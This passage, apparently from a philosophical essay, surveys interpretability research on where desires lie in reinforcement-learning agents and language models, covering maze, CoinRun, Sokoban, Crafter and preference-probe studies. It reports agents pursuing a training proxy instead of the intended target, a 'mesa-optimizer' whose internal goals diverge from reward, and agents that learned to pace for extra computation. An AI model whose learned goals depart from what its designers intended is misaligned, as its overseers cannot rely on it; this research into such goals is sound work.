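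None of these experiments recorded both the policy and the critic while an agent kept learning after its environment changed. There is even less evidence about agents that plan. The studies of MuZero measured its score or the accuracy of its world model, but none moved the reward from its usual place and checked whether the search followed the critic.

Researchers could use existing methods to train a planner on CoinRun with the coin at the end, move the coin, and record the policy's preferred move, the critic's estimates for different parts of the level, and the agent's move after 1, 10 and 100 simulations. In some runs, they could give the search the game's true rules, as He and colleagues did, so that a poor world model couldn't explain a wrong turn. If the agent then headed for whatever its critic rated highest, regardless of how strongly the policy favored other moves, that would be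 the best behavioral evidence yet that its desires lie in the critic. If its course continued to depend on both, that would give the distributed view support that the coin agent can't.

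## Interpretability: goals and values represented inside policy networks

When the coin agent runs past a coin, we can't tell from its behavior whether anything inside it registered the coin. Researchers can check by examining the activations, the numbers a network computes between input and output. They have found goals, plans and rough models of the environment inside networks trained only on rewards. If a policy contains all of these, the designer's diagram of an agent's components may be a poor guide to where its desires lie.

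### Reading activations and changing them

One method is probing, in which researchers record an agent's activations in many situations and train a simple model, the probe, to predict something of interest from them. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. If it can predict how far away the coin is, the activations carry that information.

The network may still not use the information a probe finds to choose its actions. In the earlier example of a trunk with two features, x and y, the policy's score for going right is 2x and the critic's estimate is 4x + 3y. If x responds to the end wall and y to the coin, a probe could learn from y whether a coin is in view, although y has no effect on the agent's moves. If the coin and the wall always appear together in training, x and y are always equal, and a probe for the coin would do equally well with all its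 weight on x, all on y, or half on each.

The other method is intervention. Researchers change some of the activations while the network runs and check whether its output changes. They may replace the activations with an average (ablation) or with values recorded in another situation (resampling). They may also steer the network by adding a chosen vector to them.

Functionalists define a desire partly by its effects, so only intervention can show that a state has those effects. Probing can at most show that a state correlates with the coin. Any large enough intervention will disturb a network, so researchers often compare their change with a random one of similar size.

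### Objects in CoinRun

*Understanding RL Vision* (2020), an early attempt to look inside a CoinRun agent, applied attribution to the agent's value function and policy. Attribution calculates how much each part of a hidden layer contributed to a particular output. The researchers grouped the activations into a small number of features, which detected various objects in the game. They could then show which objects on a given screen raised the value estimate and which lowered it. They also used attribution to diagnose and edit the agent.

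The detectors influenced both the critic's estimates and the policy's moves, as we would expect in a network with a shared trunk. An object detector isn't a goal, however, since an agent needs to detect obstacles just as much as coins. Attributing the value estimate to the detectors reveals something closer to evaluation, but only in the critic.

### The mouse and the cheese

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, looked for goals in one of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents. This agent had trained with the cheese in the 25 squares nearest the upper right corner. The researchers put the cheese elsewhere and collected about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner diverge. The agent reached the cheese in about 71% of them.

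Three distances helped predict whether the mouse would go to the cheese or the corner: the distance from the cheese to the corner, the straight-line distance to the cheese from the point where the two routes split, and the distance between those same two points along the maze's paths. A prediction based on all three was right 82.4% of the time. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after accounting for the number of steps, so cheese just behind a wall attracted the mouse more than cheese the same number of steps away but farther in a straight line. The researchers conclude that the network has several goals and that the situation determines which one it pursues.

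They then examined a layer about halfway through the network, whose activations form 128 grids of 16 by 16 numbers. Each grid, or channel, roughly maps the maze. In 11 of the channels, the high values moved with the cheese. To test whether these channels mattered, they replaced the channels' values with values from another maze. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the swap changed the mouse's most likely move at the fork between the routes in 40% of 200 mazes, compared with only 11% when the cheese was in the same place.

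When the researchers set one of the layer's 32,768 activations to 5.5, the mouse often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This sometimes failed, especially for places far from the mouse's usual route to the corner. They measured how well it worked by the geometric mean of the move probabilities along the direct path to a target. In 13 by 13 mazes, this was 0.647 when they changed one channel and 0.695 when they changed all 11. At those averages, the mouse would go straight to a target ten steps away 1.3% and 2.6% of the time. Moving the real cheese steered the mouse more reliably than either change, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese.

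The researchers call these channels goal representations, but their edit looks more like a change in information than in desire. The edited number may have made the network respond as if the cheese were somewhere else, just as Nora would go to a different cupboard if somebody moved the tea tin. In another experiment that supports this reading, they recorded the activations with and without cheese in a maze and called the difference the cheese vector. Subtracting it made the mouse much less likely to go for the cheese, often as though the network had not detected that it was there. Adding it had no effect, though it should have increased the pursuit if the vector measured how much the mouse wanted cheese.

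The experiment does bear on Alice, who could have gone to her office for either of two reasons. The researchers also made a vector from a maze whose top right corner was higher up, and adding it drew the mouse toward the corner. When they added this vector and subtracted the cheese vector together, both changes took effect, so the influences of the cheese and the corner are at least partly separate inside one network. Ramsey and colleagues thought networks like theirs had no such separate causes. But they also argued that a pattern of activity doesn't last the way a belief does, and that point applies to these activations too.

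### Plans in Sokoban

A policy can represent cheese that is visible on the screen without planning, so Sokoban is a better test of whether a policy can represent things that haven't happened yet. In this puzzle, a character pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The character can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that learned Sokoban without a separate world model. Its network, a design called DRC, has three layers that run three times before each move and keep a memory between moves. For each square of the board, they used linear probes to predict which side the character would next step onto it from, if ever, and which way the character would next push a box off it. Each probe used only the 32 activations for its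 square in one layer, and did far better than probes that used the board itself.

The predictions for all the squares together look like a plan, with arrows leading from boxes to targets. The plans improved when the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, which gave the network 15 extra rounds of computation. In some examples, the network first represented an obvious route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one that worked.

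The researchers then tested whether the plans guided the moves. They built 200 levels with a short and a long route to the area with the boxes, and 200 more with a short and a long route for pushing the last box to its target. The agent normally took the short route. The researchers added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares along the short route, and the vector for the correct direction to the start of the long route. An intervention counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The table compares these interventions with adding random vectors of similar size.

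| Layer of the network | Character rerouted | Random vectors | Box rerouted | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors' results varied widely, but the probes' vectors clearly did better. This is evidence that the agent uses the representations to choose its route, though it comes from one puzzle and mostly from one network design.

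In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found a similar plan, reaching about 50 moves ahead, in a network of the same type. Their agent sometimes walked in circles at the start of a level, which gave the network more time to compute, and training had rewarded this. In *Interpreting learned search*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of how the same network makes its plans.

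Researchers found that 59 of the network's 96 channels hold the plan, with different channels for different directions. A high value in a "box goes right" channel at some square means the network will push a box right from there. When the researchers wiped these channels' memory of earlier steps, the share of levels solved dropped by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels caused a drop of 10.5%, compared with 41.3% for 37 randomly chosen plan channels.

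The difference between reading and changing activations also appeared here. Changing the channels directly redirected the agent's next move in 86.3% of tests for boxes and 53.2% for the character, compared with 82.5% and 20.7% when using vectors from earlier probes. The probes had given some weight to channels that only varied along with the plan, as a probe for the coin might do with x and y.

The network builds its plan square by square, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. The weights that extend the plan work like a simple world model, because they mark the square that a move would lead to and give negative values to moves into walls. A negative value at a dead end spreads back along the path until the whole path disappears. When two good paths compete, the stronger one suppresses the other. The activations therefore represent a path, and their size determines whether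 the network keeps it, as a value estimate would.

This internal evaluation doesn't match the reward. The agent loses 0.1 points for every move in Sokoban, so solving a level in eight moves earns 0.4 points more than solving it in 12. The activations don't reflect this difference. The agent usually takes the shorter route because the two ends of that route meet sooner, and the completed route then suppresses the other. If both ends grew by one square per round, an eight-square route would join up after four rounds and a 12-square route after six. The researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes. They call the network a mesa-optimizer, AI safety researchers' term for a trained system that pursues a goal by its own internal reasoning, and consider its departure from the reward harmless.

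The agent's official critic is an output of the same network, and Taufeeque and colleagues think it probably computes its estimate by counting the squares in the plan. That would be sensible, since a plan of 20 moves loses the agent 2 points. It reverses the usual picture of an actor-critic agent, because the plan seems to come first, and both the next move and the critic's estimate depend on it.

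These results qualify the earlier verdict on the coin agent. The Sokoban agents also lacked a separate world model, yet they could represent what wasn't in front of them. Whether the coin agent's policy learned anything comparable is unknown, but CoinRun requires much less foresight, so training would have encouraged it less.

### Must a capable policy contain a world model?

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that some agents must learn a world model. These agents receive a goal as input, such as reaching one state and then another, and choose actions based on it. A goal's depth is the number of such steps it contains. An agent is competent at depth n if, for every goal up to that depth, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. With δ at 0.1, it succeeds at least 90% as often as an optimal agent.

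The proof assumes that the agent can fully observe its environment, which has a finite number of states and fixed rules. Every state must be reachable from every other, and there must be at least two actions. Under these conditions, anyone who can question the agent about enough goals can work out the probability P that an action leads from one state to another. The error is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

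The method offers the agent a choice between two goals that can't both be achieved. In a simplified example, a robot jumps at a ledge ten times, with a 70% chance of landing each time. We ask it to land either at least k times or fewer than k times, and to signal which goal it has chosen before it starts. A competent robot will choose "at least k" when k is 7 and "fewer than k" when k is 8. From this switch, we can infer that the chance of landing is about 70% without looking inside the robot. By the formula, with P at 0.7 and δ at 0.1, the error is at most 0.22 for an agent competent at depth 11 and 0.07 for one competent at depth 101.

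Agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action are an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect one needn't reveal anything about the probabilities. They also tested their method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's condition, but the method still recovered an accurate model when the agents did well on average.

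The theorem doesn't cover the coin agent, which receives no goals as input and can't return to a level once its character has died. The researchers say the theorem shows that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. An observer can infer the 70% from the robot's choices, but the network might contain no activation that represents it.

Even so, the theorem helps the case for locating desire in the policy. On the action-based theory, a desire works together with beliefs, and the coin agent's policy seemed to have no beliefs. A policy that can pursue many goals over many steps must at least contain the information that such beliefs would provide. The theorem is less helpful on what the agent wants, because whoever questions the agent supplies the goals.

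### The rules of the game in a critic's estimates

World-model content can also appear in a critic. In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) trained an agent with PPO on Crafter, a simple two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The agent earns 1 point the first time it does each of 22 things, such as collecting wood or a diamond, and gains or loses 0.1 when its health changes. The researchers changed one detail of a situation at a time and recorded how the critic's estimate responded. Because they edited the input rather than the activations, the results show what the critic responds to, but not which part of the network produces the response.

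The agent needs an iron pickaxe to collect a diamond. The researchers took 3,483 situations in which the agent was about to collect its first diamond, and made versions without the pickaxe, without any diamond, or without both. The critic gave its highest estimate to the original in 95.61% of cases, compared with 25% for a critic that ranked the four versions at random. The trained critic passed a similar test for iron and the stone pickaxe in 87.67% of cases, and valued a ripe plant above an unripe one in 99.31%.

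In 82.25% of the situations tested, the sight of water also raised the critic's value estimate most when the agent's water level was low and its health was poor. The corresponding figure for food was 83.24%. This resembles the behavior of the rats that approached the salt lever once they needed salt. But the rats had never been short of salt before, whereas the Crafter agent had often been short of water in training, and its water level was part of its input, like the fuel gauge imagined earlier.

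Calling this a world model seems a little generous. An accurate critic must respond to whatever affects future reward, which in Crafter includes the agent's tools. Nobody showed that the critic could predict the next state, as the weights of the Sokoban network seem to do. The critic also relies on a rough shortcut. When inventories from late in an episode were placed in early scenes, or the reverse, the larger inventory got the lower estimate in 89.1% of pairs, because a large inventory usually means that few points are left to earn.

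In this agent, the critic's estimates help explain the policy's behavior. In 69% of 10,000 test episodes, the character ended up in lava, which ends the episode without a penalty. Just before, the critic's estimate was below zero in about 72% of cases. The discount is enough to explain these states, which Naderi and colleagues call depressed. Losing a point of health now and regaining it 20 steps later is worth −0.1 + 0.1 × 0.99²⁰, or about −0.02, so an agent with no other reward left to gain does slightly better by ending the episode. Another agent, trained with a 2-point penalty for dying, stopped ending its episodes this way. Here the critic and the policy had learned much the same thing from the reward, though the critic didn't steer the character into the lava.

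### What a language model prefers

Language models are a different case because most of them learn a great deal before receiving any reward. Oscar Gilg has looked for states in them that represent how good something is, not just what it is. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, two open models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, chose between pairs of tasks, and linear probes learned to predict these choices from the models' activations.

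The model's choices are consistent enough to be worth predicting. An earlier write-up, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, scored each task by how often the model chose it. Scores from three repeat runs correlated with the originals at 0.94, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The model strongly preferred math and fiction, and strongly avoided harmful requests and topics close to safety.

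A probe could predict a model's choices between tasks merely by detecting that a task is about math. But the state these probes picked out tracked the model's preferences as they shifted with different prompts and situations, which is evidence that the probes detected more than a task's subject. In Gemma, adding the probe's vector to the activations also controlled which task the model chose. The write-up treats such states as relevant to whether language models have welfare, though one can accept that the states guide choices and leave that question open.

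The vector works across personas, the characters a model can adopt. A probe trained on the usual helpful assistant also predicted and steered the choices of different characters, including an evil one whose preferences tended to be the opposite of the assistant's. A feature for "harmless" couldn't do this, since the two characters disagree about harm. The vector seems to represent something like "the current character favors this".

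Lu, Song and Wang (2025) report a related result for judgments in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*. Across a range of models, they found that quite different kinds of evaluation lay mostly along a single dimension of the activations. Anthropic has also studied emotion concepts in language models.

Butlin mentions Gilg's and Anthropic's work and suggests that this effect comes more from persona modeling than from reinforcement learning after the initial training. A model that learns to predict text by many different writers has to predict their choices, and a state that represents a character's likes would help it do so. When the model produces text as that character, the same state affects what the character does. Butlin notes effects on task choice and error detection.

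If he is right, a policy can acquire an evaluative state with no critic and no TD error. Someone who thinks desires must come from reward learning would have to deny that this state is a desire. It is also unclear whose desire it would be. An actor who plays Macbeth has to represent Macbeth's ambition, and the representation affects what he says on stage, but he doesn't want to be king of Scotland. The actor has wishes of his own, though, while a language model always produces text as one character or another, so there may be nothing else whose preferences could differ from the character's.

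### One component, or the same division inside it?

Many of these findings suggest that a policy can contain several functions that designers assign to separate components. One reading is that the policy realizes the agent's desires by itself, since it can both evaluate options and act on them. The other is that the division between critic, policy and world model has reappeared inside the policy, so the agent's desires are still spread over several parts.

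Applying the swap test to parts of a policy can help decide between these readings. If evaluation is a separate part, changing that part alone should make the agent pursue something else while leaving its skill and its information about the world intact. If no such change is possible, it makes more sense to treat the policy as one realizer.

The maze agent passes only half of this test. Changing one activation sent the mouse somewhere else, and it could still navigate the maze. But the change probably altered where the network located the cheese, so the part the researchers found looks more like a belief than a desire. To find a part that evaluates, they would have to make the mouse prefer a different kind of object wherever it lay. A good subject would be the agent that learned to reach a yellow diagonal line and then preferred a yellow gem to a red line. Making that agent choose by shape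 instead of color in every maze would come closer to giving it a new desire.

In the Sokoban agent, the weights that extend a path can be distinguished from the activations that hold it, so something like a world model is a distinct part of the network. Evaluation is not separate in this way, because the same activations represent a route and determine whether the network keeps it. Bush and colleagues' interventions made the agent take a longer route without changing its goal, since it still put the boxes on the targets.

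The preference vector in Gemma is the best candidate for a separate evaluator, since steering along it changes which task the model chooses. The case would be stronger if researchers showed that the steered model still describes the tasks correctly and does them as well as before. Otherwise, steering might change the choice by changing how the model understands the tasks.

On this evidence, the division between world model, evaluation and choice reappears only in part. The Sokoban network has a rough world model but combines evaluation and choice, while Gemma may have a separate evaluator. This could give some support to the view that desire lies in the critic, because an evaluator inside the policy would still operate after training, unlike the coin agent's critic. But that view would then place desire in whatever evaluates the agent's options, rather than in the component that engineers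 call the critic.

Finding parts inside a policy also doesn't refute the single-realizer view, since its defenders can accept that the one component has several parts, as they can with the diamond. Such findings support the distributed view more strongly if we count components by the separate effects of changing them, which is the most useful of the criteria discussed earlier for networks that share a trunk. By that criterion, the Sokoban agent's desire to get boxes onto targets depends on at least the channels that mark the targets, the weights that extend the paths, and the channels that hold the plan.

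### What a steerable feature lacks

If a feature reliably changes what an agent pursues, that shows only that the feature plays desire's role in action. The researchers intervened on trained networks and didn't test whether the features would also affect learning. If an edited activation led the mouse to an empty square, the mouse would receive no reward there. With learning turned on, it might soon stop responding to the edited channel, or the critic might give the empty square a high value for a while, and the experiments don't show which would happen.

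The Sokoban plan more plausibly has a role in learning, because the critic's estimate seems to depend on it. Suppose an edit replaced a long detour in the plan with a shorter route, and this raised the critic's estimate for the next state by 0.5. With γ at 0.99, the TD error for the move that led there would rise by about 0.5, and training would make that move more likely. The same activations would then help both to choose the agent's moves and to train it. This would matter on Schroeder's theory, which doesn't count a state that only guides action as a desire. Once training stopped, the plan would still guide the agent but would no longer contribute to its learning.

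None of these features clearly resembles pleasure either. As in CoinRun, the maze episode ends at the reward, so the mouse can't respond after getting it. The preference vector predicts which task a model will choose, so it is closer to "wanting" than to "liking". A state like "liking" would have to respond when the model completed a task it favored. Butlin's conditions for a good or bad feeling are easier to meet, and he thinks that many apparently evaluative states in AI systems are candidates, even without ongoing reinforcement learning. A candidate state would be a feeling only if the system were conscious, and being a candidate doesn't establish that.

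Stability is harder to judge, since human desires aren't fully stable. Nora may forget about tea until she walks past a café and still like it. The mouse's response to nearby cheese could be a desire of this kind. But Nora can also set out for tea from across town, whereas the mouse often ignored distant cheese, and editing the cheese channels couldn't send it to every location in the maze. Lewis might call its interest in cheese an imperfect occupant of the role.

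The preference vector generalizes better across situations, because it tracks what different characters favor. But a change of character can reverse which options it marks as preferred. To predict what the model will choose, we need to know the character as well as the vector, so the vector alone can't be the whole of any particular desire.

The Sokoban plans carry over best to new conditions. Taufeeque and colleagues extended their network to much larger puzzles than those it trained on, and Bush and colleagues give examples of plans that adapt to extra boxes and to walls that appear or vanish. But the aim in all these puzzles was still to get boxes onto targets. The coin agent also coped well with new levels as long as the coin stayed at the end. A comparable test for Sokoban would train an agent on levels where the targets always lay along one wall, for example, then move the targets elsewhere.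 Researchers could check whether the agent's plans led to the targets or to the wall, and compare the plans with the critic's estimates for the same positions.
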